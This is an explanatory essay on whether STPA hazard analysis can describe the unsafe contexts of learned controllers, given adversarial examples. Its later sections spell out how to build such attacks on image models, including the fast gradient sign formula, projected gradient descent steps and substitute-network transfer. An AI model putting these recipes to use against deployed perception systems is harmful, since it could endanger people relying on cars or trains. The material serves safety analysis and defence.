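# Adversarial examples and whether the unsafe contexts of learned controllers can be described

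## What does a hazard analyst mean by a context, and what is an adversarial example?

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that tries to work out how a system could cause harm before it does. An analyst takes the design of an aircraft brake, a train door or a reactor valve, identifies which of its actions would be dangerous and under what conditions, and turns the findings into requirements for the engineers. This assumes that someone can describe the conditions in words. In machine learning, an adversarial example is an input that differs so slightly from an ordinary one that a person sees nothing important in the change, but that makes a trained model give a wrong answer. The most famous examples are photographs. They matter to hazard analysis wherever engineers let a trained model steer or brake, or process sensor data for a system that does. If a change that nobody can see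 or name can turn a safe action into a dangerous one, it is unclear what an analyst could write down as the condition to avoid.

### The four steps of STPA

Older methods of hazard analysis, such as fault trees, focus mostly on components that break. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Nancy Leveson's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control, so it also covers accidents in which every component worked as its designers intended. Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook for practising engineers divides the method into four steps.

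First, the analysts define the purpose of the analysis. They list the losses that stakeholders will not accept, such as deaths or damage to the vehicle. They then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. If a nuclear plant releases radioactive material, the wind may carry it away from people, but the release is still a hazard because the engineers have some control over the plant but not over the wind.

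Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of feedback loops. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller contains a control algorithm, which selects the actions, and a process model, which represents the state of the process. The process model can be wrong. As the legs of the Mars Polar Lander unfolded during its descent in 1999, their sensors briefly gave a false signal of touchdown. The process model then wrongly indicated that the craft was on the ground, so the software shut down the engines and the lander fell the last 40 metres. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a set of workshop slides that follows the same four steps, uses this case to make the point that no single component had failed.

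The third step is the one that matters most here. The analysts go through the control actions one by one and look for unsafe control actions. A control action is unsafe if, in a particular context and with the environment at its worst, it will lead to a hazard. There are four ways for this to happen:

- the controller withholds an action that safety requires;
- it gives an action that causes a hazard;
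- it gives a potentially safe action too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops a continuing action too soon or keeps it up too long.

Leveson and Thomas write each unsafe control action as a sentence with five parts. In one of their examples, which concerns an airliner's automatic brake, the source is the automatic brake, the type is "provides", the control action is the brake command, and the context is "during a normal takeoff". The fifth part links the action to a hazard, here slowing down after the speed at which the crew can no longer safely abandon the take-off. The context is the most important part. Nobody would build a brake that was always dangerous to use, so the sentence must specify the conditions in which braking is unsafe. These are the actual conditions, whatever the controller takes them to be. The analyst can then rewrite the sentence as a requirement that the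 automatic brake must not provide the brake command during a normal take-off.

In the fourth step, the analyst identifies loss scenarios, which describe how an unsafe control action could occur or how a hazard could follow even from a correct command. For example, the automatic brake might fail to act after a landing because the runway is wet. The wheels may slide over the water without spinning up, so the touchdown signal never arrives and the process model still represents the aircraft as airborne. In a scenario of the second kind, the computer sends the right command, but the brakes have lost hydraulic pressure.

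### Contexts as combinations of named values

In early applications of STPA, analysts found contexts largely by careful thought. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, gave contexts a formal structure and applied it to automatic train doors. (At the time, Thomas called unsafe control actions "hazardous control actions".) The doors have three hazards: they may close on a person in the doorway, open while the train is moving or is not aligned with a platform, or keep people inside during an emergency.

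Formally, a hazardous control action is a four-tuple (S, T, CA, C). S is the controller, T is the type, CA is the control action and C is the context. In this version, T has only two values, Provided and Not Provided. For the most obvious danger, S is the train door controller, T is Provided, CA is the open door command and C is "train is moving". A four-tuple qualifies only if it causes one of the hazards on the list. In the later handbook, the hazard became the fifth part of the sentence.

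Thomas defines the context C in terms of variables and their values. A variable V is an attribute of the system or its surroundings, such as train motion, and can take values VL, such as stopped or moving. A condition is one variable with one value, CO = (V, VL), and a context is a combination of conditions, C = (CO₁, CO₂, …), in which no variable appears twice. The variables come from the wording of the hazards. Movement and platforms appear in the second hazard, so train motion and train position are variables. An emergency appears in the third, so the presence of an emergency is also a variable.

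These three variables have two values each, so the open door command has eight contexts. They fit in five rows because the train's position makes no difference in some of them.

| Train motion | Emergency | Train position | Hazardous to open at any time? | Hazardous if too early? | Hazardous if too late? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Doesn't matter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving | Yes | Doesn't matter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
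| Stopped | Yes | Doesn't matter | No | No | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Not aligned with platform | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Aligned with platform | No | No | No |

The third row shows why timing has its own columns. The controller should open the doors of a stationary train in an emergency, but opening them late is dangerous. In the second row, passengers on a burning train that is still moving are in danger whether the doors open or stay shut. Thomas marks opening as hazardous there on the assumption that people can escape into the next carriage. A second table covers cases where the controller withholds the command, and it needs one more variable, whether a person is in the doorway. If the train is at a platform and the doors have closed on somebody, failing to reopen them is hazardous.

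Much of this a computer can do. Given the variables and their values, it can generate every combination, and the engineers then strike out the harmless ones. What remains translates directly into a specification. Let HP(H, S, CA, C) be true exactly when hazard H results from controller S providing action CA in context C, and let R(S, CA, C) be true when the design requires S to provide CA in C. Safety then demands, for every hazard, controller, action and context,

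HP(H, S, CA, C) ⇒ ¬R(S, CA, C).

A matching function, HNP, covers the cases where withholding the action causes the hazard, and HNP implies R. If HP and HNP both hold for the same action in the same context, no specification can satisfy both demands, and the design needs to change. A program can detect such conflicts but cannot resolve them.

The method assumes that a context is a combination of a few named values, and that only those values determine whether an action is hazardous. Two moments when the train is stationary, aligned and free of emergencies are the same context, whatever the weather and whoever is on the platform. Thomas (2013) acknowledges, in a doctoral thesis with the same title, that the method still relies on the analyst to find the relevant variables and values, so the generated list is complete only for those the analyst found.

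The analyst also has to choose each variable's values carefully. Train speed is continuous, but for the doors the analyst only needs to distinguish zero from nonzero speed. Thomas argues in the thesis that the values can be this coarse as long as they cover every possibility. "Open" and "closed" are not enough for a door, because it can also be partly open. The same approach worked for a much larger system, a nuclear power plant, where the decision to close a steam valve required only four variables (whether a tube has ruptured, whether each of two pipes is leaking, and whether the backup cooling is adequate). With two values each, these make sixteen rows.

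### Controllers that learn

Real controllers receive sensor readings and have to infer values like "emergency" or "ruptured" from them. In the thesis, the train doors have a dozen such readings, among them a light curtain across the doorway, three speed sensors and several detectors for fire, smoke and gas. Written rules connect these readings to the variables in the table. In the nuclear example, one rule infers a ruptured tube when the water level in the steam generator is too high or when a sensor detects radioactivity in the water. An engineer can read, dispute and correct such a rule. The process model of a conventional controller therefore has named parts, and their names can be the same ones the analyst used for the contexts.

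With a learned controller, this correspondence may disappear. A learned controller uses a trained model, not written rules, to choose its actions or interpret its sensor data. To build one that steers a car, engineers might collect many camera frames, each paired with the steering angle a human driver chose, and have a training program adjust the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs are close to the driver's. The model doesn't need to contain a variable for "pedestrian ahead", or a rule about what to do when there is one. In other designs, the model only turns the image into a label such as "stop sign", and ordinary software decides to brake. The label is a named variable, but the step from image to label is just as opaque. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, list the driving tasks in which such models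 can be attacked, including recognizing traffic signs, detecting other vehicles, predicting their paths and marking out lanes.

The inputs also differ in scale. The door controller has a dozen readings, most with two possible values. A small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, too many for an analyst to give each its own column.

Road-vehicle safety engineers have their own terms for the conditions in which a system can and cannot work safely. The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions under which a system is designed to work, such as dry motorways in daylight below a certain speed. The term comes from the SAE standard that also defines the levels of driving automation. A triggering condition is a condition in the world or the input that exposes a weakness in the system and makes its output hazardous. A typical example is a low sun that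 blinds a camera. This term comes from ISO 21448, the standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", which covers harm from systems that have no fault in the usual sense but are not good enough for the situation.

Operational design domains and triggering conditions are not quite the same as contexts in STPA. The operational design domain limits which contexts the analysts have to consider. A triggering condition helps to explain why the system acted as it did, so in STPA it would usually appear in a loss scenario. But engineers describe all three in terms of weather, light, road types, speeds and objects, and all three are useful only as far as those terms can pick out the situations that matter.

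### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make an image-recognition network misclassify a picture by adding a hardly perceptible change. They found the change by searching for whatever would increase the network's error most. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different pictures.

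A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published the best-known illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They raised or lowered each pixel value in a photograph of a panda by the same tiny amount, choosing the direction that would increase the error of a widely used network called GoogLeNet. According to a caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the pictures, the network classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. A human observer sees no difference between the two.

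An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, usually on purpose, so that a model makes an error even though a person would judge the input's meaning unchanged. The attack is called targeted if the attacker wants a particular error, such as the model reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and untargeted if any error will do.

"Slightly" needs a measure, and the usual one is a perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make. Yan and Yin write it in the standard way. If x₀ is the original input and x̃ the altered one, the attacker may use any x̃ for which

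‖x̃ − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where ε is the budget and the subscript p says how to measure distance. With p = ∞ the distance is the greatest change to any single pixel value, so that the attacker may alter all the pixels as long as none moves by more than ε. With p = 2 it is the ordinary straight-line distance, and a large change to a few pixels can cost as much as a small change to many.

For the panda, Goodfellow and colleagues used the first measure with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. They reasoned that a camera or file format discards differences smaller than its precision, so a classifier should give the same answer for two inputs that differ by less than that.

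The budget only approximates human judgement, and the right size depends on the material. For handwritten digits, where almost every pixel is either ink or blank paper, the same researchers allowed a change of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change is easy to see, but people can still read the digits easily. A simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a stronger network got 89.4% wrong. The definition therefore requires only that the meaning stay the same, even if the change is visible.

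A wrong label on a photograph harms nobody by itself, but suppose a camera and a trained model take over monitoring the train's doorway. The model receives two frames of a passenger halfway through the door, and the difference between them is too small for anyone to notice. The controller holds the doors open on the first frame and closes them on the second. Closing them is hazardous in both cases, and a context table would put both frames in the same row. Could an analyst, by adding variables or dividing their values more finely, ever describe what distinguishes the frame on which the controller acts safely from the other?

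## What would it take for unsafe contexts to have a describable boundary?

To state exactly what follows from a pair of inputs like the two frames of the train doorway, let X be the set of raw inputs that the controller could receive, such as camera frames. Let d map each input to its description, which is the row of the context table that fits the scene when the input was recorded. Let U be the set of inputs on which the controller acts unsafely.

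U depends on what one particular controller does after its training, and another controller with the same job would have a different U. U is therefore different from the set of contexts in which closing the doors is hazardous, which the table already contains as "a person is in the doorway".

An input can also be longer than one frame. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, a method for tracing dangerous driving back to errors in a car's software, point out that a car that briefly fails to detect an obstacle can often make up for it by braking harder afterwards. If the failure persists, the car may crash. For a car, the members of X might therefore be recordings a few seconds long, which doesn't change the argument.

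### The argument in steps

1. An analyst describes situations with a limited set of variables and values that people can apply. Every input x then has one description d(x), and a statement in this vocabulary is true either of all the inputs that share a description or of none of them.
2. An adversarial example differs from its original by a change that, to a person, leaves the meaning as it was. The two inputs therefore share a description in any vocabulary that people can use.
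3. For learned controllers, there are such pairs in which the controller acts safely on the original and unsafely on the altered input. The original is outside U and the altered input is inside it.
4. Therefore no statement in a usable vocabulary is true of all the inputs in U and of no others.
5. To list the unsafe contexts of a controller, an analyst needs such a statement.
6. Therefore nobody can list the unsafe contexts of a learned controller.

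Step 4 follows from the earlier steps by elementary logic. Each statement in the vocabulary selects a set of rows. If a statement is true of the altered frame, it selects that frame's row. The original frame has the same row, so the statement is also true of the original, on which the controller acted safely. Logicians call this reasoning Padoa's method and use it to show that certain notions are not enough to define another. They look for two models that differ only in the notion in question. Hodges (2007), in *Tarski on Padoa's method*, applies it to the number line and shows that in first-order logic "a lies between b and c" cannot be defined in terms of "a is as far from b as c is from d".

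The converse also holds. If no row contains both safe and unsafe inputs, an analyst can define U exactly by listing the rows that contain unsafe inputs. This is obvious for a finite table, but the corresponding result for theories in first-order logic, Beth's definability theorem, requires a proof. That theorem is the starting point of *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026).

The argument's premises are easier to dispute than its logic. The claim that such pairs exist is empirical, and a single pair shows only that one row is mixed. The unsafe inputs as a whole would be hard to describe only if most rows contained such pairs.

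The claim also depends on limiting descriptions to vocabularies that people can read, check and turn into requirements. U itself is precisely defined. Once training has stopped, a network is a fixed function, and its decision boundary, the surface in the space of inputs where its answer changes, is a definite set. An analyst could in principle describe U exactly by making every pixel value a variable. But even a small picture has about 150,000 values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of rows in that table would have more than 360,000 digits.

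Finally, safety engineers may deny that they need an exact statement. According to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), completely specifying the right output for every input is infeasible in all but the most trivial applications, so safety requirements have to be constraints that allow bounded deviation from the truth. In an example from *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), the box that a pedestrian detector draws around a person may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

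### The nearest published statements

No single text seems to contain the whole argument. The rows come from STPA and the pairs from research on adversarial examples. Safety engineers who work on automated driving often discuss the mismatch between rows and pixels. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020), by a group at Bosch, describes it most clearly.

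They observe that people analyse a system's weaknesses in terms of meaning, breaking a difficult scene down into the lighting, the type and position of the objects, and what everyone in it is doing. A deep network instead learns correlations between pixel values and labels. It divides the space of inputs into regions, one for each answer. These regions are not convex, which means a straight line between two points in a region may pass outside it. They write that giving the regions a meaning in human terms is "largely impossible".

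Willers and colleagues see two consequences for safety work. Engineers can hardly trace a network's output back to causes in the data, which hinders established methods such as fault trees. They can also hardly tell in advance which rare situations will be critical for the network, because it responds to the data and not to what the scene means. This makes it hard to decide what to test.

Some of the same engineers later expanded the list of nine safety concerns to fourteen in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024). One concern on the longer list is that engineers can specify an operational design domain only to a very limited degree. To plan a path through an intersection, software needs a description of lanes, signs and other traffic. For a camera system, the description must also cover light, weather, colours and textures.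 At the level of pixels the combinations are practically infinite, so a detailed specification is impossible and an operational design domain can only be a coarse approximation in words. Brittleness is a separate concern on the list. A network is brittle if its output changes a lot when its input changes in a way that doesn't affect the meaning. In one example, an adversarial patch in the scene makes a network miss a stop sign, and Abrecht and colleagues classify the patch as a triggering condition.

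Both groups still use hazard analysis, even without an exact description of the unsafe inputs. Willers and colleagues match each concern with countermeasures such as targeted testing. They also think carmakers can probably neglect the threat of direct changes to pixel values, because the attacker would need access to the image data inside the vehicle. Abrecht and colleagues recommend using the coarse description to plan what data to collect, and relying on varied recordings from real roads for the details nobody specified. Continuing the analysis in this way is reasonable only if some weaker kind of description is good enough.

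### The boundary region

Rough set theory, a branch of mathematics that dates from the early 1980s, deals with objects that people can tell apart only by a limited set of attributes. Doctors face this problem when they want to define a disease by its symptoms but find that some patients with a given set of symptoms have the disease and others do not. The theory encloses the set of interest between two sets that the available attributes can express. Write [x] for the set of all inputs with the same description as x. Then

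Lower(U) = {x : [x] ⊆ U},

Upper(U) = {x : [x] ∩ U ≠ ∅},

Boundary(U) = Upper(U) − Lower(U).

The lower approximation consists of the rows in which the controller acts unsafely on every input, and the upper approximation consists of those in which it acts unsafely on at least one. The boundary region consists of the mixed rows, which are in the upper approximation but not the lower. U has an exact description only when this region is empty.

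The safe inputs have the same boundary region as the unsafe ones. An analyst who cannot describe exactly where the controller fails therefore cannot describe exactly where it works, which an ideal operational design domain would do. Adding a variable divides rows, so it may separate the safe inputs in a mixed row from the unsafe ones, and it can never make an unmixed row mixed.

### Four senses of "describable"

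A description of U could be any of the following:

- **Exact:** a statement that is true of every input in U and of no others.
- **Conservative:** a statement that is true of every input in U and perhaps of many safe inputs too.
- **Probabilistic:** a failure rate for each row.
- **Computed:** a program that takes an input and decides whether it belongs to U, even if nobody can put the program's rule into words.

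Mixed rows rule out exact descriptions, but a conservative one always exists, because "the controller is switched on" is true of every unsafe input. The tightest conservative description that a vocabulary allows is the upper approximation. Avoiding everything it covers means giving up all the safe operation in the boundary region. Engineers have to keep that loss small, since a car that never moves is safe but useless. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) deals with cars whose cameras misread the road in fog. It rules out trivial solutions such as "always brake and stop" by requiring the corrected system to interfere as little as possible with normal driving, and adds that interference is not straightforward to measure.

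Failure rates work well for mixed rows. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) writes the rate as p(e|S), the probability of an error e given a description S. S is a combination of conditions, such as "male, and more than 90% hidden from view", much like a context in STPA. But a rate depends on where the inputs come from. If engineers measure it on ordinary traffic, they learn little about how often the controller will fail when someone is searching for inputs that make it fail. Even without an attacker, they need statistical acceptance criteria to decide which rates are low enough.

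A computed description would be a program that decides whether the controller's action is unsafe in a given context. Running the controller reveals the action, but the program would also need to know what is really in front of the camera. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* about a model's "scope", the set of inputs on which it is correct. They call the definition purely theoretical, since applying it would require both the true answer and the model's answer for any input. A program that had all the true answers would make a better controller than the one it was checking. Run-time monitors only estimate membership of U, and a certified bound covers only the neighbourhood of a single input.

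### An emergency brake with eight rows

Suppose a learned controller operates a car's emergency brake using images from a camera. The analyst uses three two-valued variables, which are whether a pedestrian is ahead, whether the car is slow or fast, and whether it is day or night, so there are eight rows. In the four rows with a pedestrian, the controller acts unsafely if it doesn't brake. In the other four, it acts unsafely if it brakes hard for no reason, because the vehicle behind may hit the car. Each row contains a million images, and the controller acts unsafely on 100 images in each row, or one in 10,000.

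Every row is now mixed, so a conservative analyst has to mark all eight as unsafe, which rules out driving altogether. The probabilistic description is the same table with a rate of 0.0001 in every row.

Now suppose that one image in a hundred shows fog and that all the failures occur in fog. With fog as a fourth variable, the table has sixteen rows. The eight rows without fog contain no failures, and each foggy row contains 100 failures among 10,000 images. "Fog" is now a conservative description, and a car that refuses to drive in fog gives up only about 1% of its safe operation. If the failures are unrelated to fog, the new variable doesn't help, because each million images splits into 990,000 clear ones with 99 failures and 10,000 foggy ones with one failure.

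| | Eight rows | Sixteen rows, all failures in fog | Sixteen rows, failures unrelated to fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows without failures | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Mixed rows | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Failure rate in each mixed row | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Safe images lost if the car avoids all mixed rows | 100% | about 1% | 100% |

It isn't obvious how an analyst would think of fog. Thomas draws the variables from the hazards, and a hazard such as "the car hits a pedestrian" doesn't include the weather. Czarnecki and Kuwajima classify the conditions of a driving scenario by whether they affect the harm that dangerous behaviour would cause and whether they affect what the sensors receive. An obstacle ahead affects both. Road friction affects only the harm, and the obstacle's colour affects only the camera image. Fog is mostly like colour, and so are the tiny changes in an adversarial example. To describe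 U, an analyst has to search among conditions that make no difference to whether the car should brake, and the list of hazards doesn't help to find them.

Real failures sometimes cluster under a describable condition, though less neatly than in the fog example. Gannamaneni and colleagues tested an image classifier on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, all of which it should have labelled as persons. It got 94.44% right. Many of its errors involved hats, and it often labelled these pictures "artifact", probably because it treated the hat as the main object. The error rate for women in hats was 69%. But the figures imply that people in hats, who appear in about 5% of the photographs, account for fewer than two fifths of the errors, so a "hat" variable would leave most of the failures in the other rows.

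Dario and colleagues measured what conservative descriptions cost in a system that helps to land aircraft. A small network had to locate the runway in 2,212 synthetic images, and by a strict standard of accuracy it made errors on 20.2% of them. The researchers described a normal approach by permitted ranges for six variables, including the distance to the runway and the aircraft's pitch and roll. Rejecting every image outside those ranges meant losing 15.9% of all the images even though the network had handled them correctly. It also did little to separate the failures from the successes. From the published figures, the error rate works out at about 22% outside the ranges and 20% inside. (The ranges define a realistic landing, so there was no guarantee that they would predict errors.)

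The same researchers then added artificial fog to the images. At the heaviest setting the error rate rose to 29.3%, so the network still got most of the foggy images right. A check on four simple properties of the picture, such as brightness and colour saturation, caught nearly all of the failures, but it also needlessly rejected two thirds of all the images.

### Can one more variable split off the adversarial failures?

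Adversarial examples are harder to describe than fog, because a person can see fog but, by definition, sees no change in what an adversarial input means. Some adversarial examples do carry visible marks, such as speckle or a sticker, and an analyst could add a variable for those. But most stickers do no harm, so the new row would mix safe and unsafe cases, and a conservative description would make the car stop for every sticker. If the change is too small to see, the analyst can't add even that variable.

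The analyst could instead name the cause, "someone has altered the image to mislead the controller". This is a valid context because it is a fact about the system and its surroundings, whether or not anybody can see it. It would put all the deliberate attacks into their own rows, and the obvious requirement would be to keep attackers away from the camera and its data. This fits the usual division of work in the car industry, where, as Yan and Yin note, research on adversarial examples normally counts as cybersecurity. But the approach fails if unaltered images can cause the same kind of error, because the rows without tampering are then mixed as well. Although the analyst can write the condition down, the controller also can't respond to it unless a program detects tampering when it happens.

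*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a reason to doubt that such a program would be much easier to build than a controller that resists the attacks. Tramèr considers a detector that can either classify an image or reject it. If the detector classifies an ordinary image x correctly, and either classifies correctly or rejects every image within a distance ε of x, Tramèr can construct from it a classifier that never rejects an image and is correct on every image within ε/2 of x.

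Let x̂ be such an image. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier uses the detector's answer. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of x̂ until it finds one that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's answer for that image. The search always succeeds, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x, so the detector's answer for that image is correct.

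The theorem shows that a reliable detector would imply a robust classifier for changes half as large as those the detector handles, although the search would take far too long in practice. It leaves open whether good detectors are possible. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed performance implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed at the time. Writing a program that reliably fills in an "adversarial" column in the braking table would therefore be nearly as hard as building a controller that didn't need the column.

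A learned detector would also have unsafe inputs of its own, and we would have to ask whether those could be described. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) similarly excludes learned detectors from its method for describing operational design domains, because each would need its own training, assurance and operational design domain. A variable that people can apply themselves would avoid this regress. Whether one exists depends on what the small changes do inside the network and whether they act on anything a person could learn to name.

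## How can a change that nobody notices alter what a controller does?

Suppose the camera model that watches the train doorway is about as simple as a trained model can be. It multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score,

s = w·x + b,

where x is the list of pixel values, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. When the score is above zero, the controller treats the doorway as occupied and holds the doors open. A colour picture 224 pixels square contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Let each value lie between 0 and 1, and let each weight be either 0.01 or −0.01.

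An attacker now changes every value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, lowering the values with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.00004, but all 150,528 changes together lower it by about 5.9. An image of a passenger that scored 3 now scores −2.9, and the doors close. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out and the score would typically have moved by about 0.015. Engineers who tested this model with random noise of the same size would almost certainly miss the problem.

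### From a weighted sum to a deep network

Goodfellow and colleagues gave this explanation in 2014. With n inputs, an average weight of size m and a budget of ε, the score can move by εmn, so the possible shift grows with the number of inputs even if no single pixel changes any more than before. A deep network responds to a small enough change almost as a weighted sum would, with the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient lists how fast the network's error rises as each pixel value rises. Training software already computes a similar list for the network's internal numbers, so an attacker with a copy of the network can get this one with little computation.

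The fast gradient sign method, which produced the altered panda, uses the gradient once. The attacker takes only the sign of each component and multiplies it by the budget:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

where J is the error for the correct label y and θ stands for the network's internal numbers. For a linear model with two classes, no other change within the budget does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a model of this kind that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. A budget of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. The pattern they added to the digits was simply the signs of the weights, and a person looking at it would not readily connect it with 3s or 7s.

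In a deep network the gradient changes from place to place, so one long step can go wrong. Projected gradient descent takes many short steps:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the error at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. If a value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the limit. Keep it within the range that an image allows.
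5. Repeat from step 2 until the network makes the error or the steps run out.

In symbols, xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y))), where Π is the correction in step 4. Despite the attack's name, it follows the gradient upwards to increase the error. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used these worst-case images to train networks, a method called adversarial training. The attack has outlasted most of the defences researchers have tried against it, and Yan and Yin still treat it as the standard gradient-based attack.

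An attacker without a copy of the network can estimate the gradient from the network's answers to many slightly different inputs, or build a substitute network and attack that. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin mention both methods in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*. Attacking a substitute works because a change that fools one network often fools another. The linear explanation accounts for this if networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this explanation by giving a linear model the digits that had fooled a deep network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

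The linear explanation has drawn two objections. The first, in *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018), is that the original score w·x also grows with the number of inputs, so changing each pixel by the same small amount need not become more dangerous as inputs are added. The paper concludes that linear models don't suffer from adversarial examples, which the model that confused 3s and 7s seems to contradict. But the effect of a shift does depend on the size of the original score. If the doorway model's scores were typically in the hundreds, a shift of 5.9 would rarely matter. Scores will be that large only if the weights and the pixel values line up well. Bastounis and colleagues note that when w and x are random and have many components, w·x is far smaller than the product of their lengths, so a small step along w can reverse its sign.

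The other objection comes from an experiment. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at creases, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the pieces along straight lines leading away from an image. The image and its adversarial example lay on different pieces, and the line towards the adversarial example crossed more creases than lines in random directions did. The network is therefore not linear over the whole distance, although the 2014 argument assumed it was. The attack still works because it needs the gradient only to find a good direction. The linear explanation has held up well as an account of why the attack takes so little computation, but it doesn't explain why a network has the gradient it has.

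If a controller were exactly linear, a single inequality, w·x + b ≤ 0, would describe its unsafe inputs among all pictures with a passenger in the doorway. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar regularity in a deep network. As they moved further from a digit in the direction of the attack, the wrong answers filled a continuous stretch rather than small, scattered pockets. But the inequality's variables are single pixel values, which mean nothing to a person.

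### What errors in noise reveal about distance

Random noise is a poor way to attack a network, but the errors it does cause give a good estimate of how close the nearest error is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out the relation. Add to every pixel value a random amount from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose that the network's decision boundary is flat and lies at distance d from the clean image. Only the part of the noise at right angles to the boundary can carry the image across, and that part has standard deviation σ however many pixels there are. The share of noisy images that end up on the wrong side is then μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Solving for the distance gives

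d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and errors on 1% of the noisy images, d is about 0.23. The formula for d does not include n, the number of pixel values, but the typical length of the noise, σ√n, grows with n.

| Number of values in the input | Distance to the boundary | Typical length of the noise | Noise length ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.7 |
| 3,072 (picture of 32 × 32 pixels) | 0.23 | 5.5 | 24 |
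| 150,528 (picture of 224 × 224 pixels) | 0.23 | 39 | 167 |

For the largest picture, occasional errors under heavy, visible noise imply that another error lies 167 times closer to the original picture. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly across the picture, alters each value by about 0.0006, which is far too little to see.

A real network's boundary is not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, because computing the exact distance is infeasible. They tested several networks, some trained on CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and others on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). Most images lay close to the formula's predicted line. In noise with σ = 0.08, for example, one network labelled a photograph of a panda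 "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of cases. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search allowing any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

They also plotted a flat slice through the space of images that contained the clean photograph, an image misclassified because of random noise and an image misclassified because of the attack. Both misclassified images lay in one connected region with a nearly straight edge. In that slice, the adversarial example was special only in being closer to the clean photograph.

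This partly helps an analyst, because noise can be named and measured, and the failure rate in noise gives a rough idea of how near the hidden failures are. But it doesn't give the analyst a row to avoid. A picture with noise of length 39 belongs in a "noisy" row, where the network is right 99% of the time, but a change of length 0.23 leaves a picture looking clean, so it stays in the original's row.

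Such a change doesn't have to come from an attacker. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on very noisy pictures, and it got 57% of them right. It got 10% right on the compressed image files that the same benchmark distributes, although a person can hardly see the effect of the compression. On one picture, compression changed the network's answer from "space shuttle", with 99% confidence, to "submarine".

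### Are nearby errors inevitable?

The noise formula starts from a measured error rate. Several mathematical results go further and show that, under certain assumptions, any classifier must have errors or boundaries close to most of its inputs. They rely on concentration of measure. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of a point's n coordinates sum to 1, so each square averages 1/n. With n = 150,528, a typical coordinate is about 0.0026. If one coordinate measures height above the equator, nearly every point on the sphere is very close to the equator. Bastounis and colleagues use this example to show how a boundary that divides such a sphere in half can be near almost every input.

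Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a problem in which the right answer is always certain. A network had to decide which of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point came from. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then searched for errors by moving points only along their own sphere, so that the right answer could not change. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas no two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were closer together than 1.25.

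They also proved a bound. If any model is right on a share p of the inner sphere, with p at least one half, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n.

For 1% errors in 500 dimensions this is about 0.10. The errors may have any shape, but a round cap keeps them furthest from everything else, and in 500 dimensions even a cap that covers 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator.

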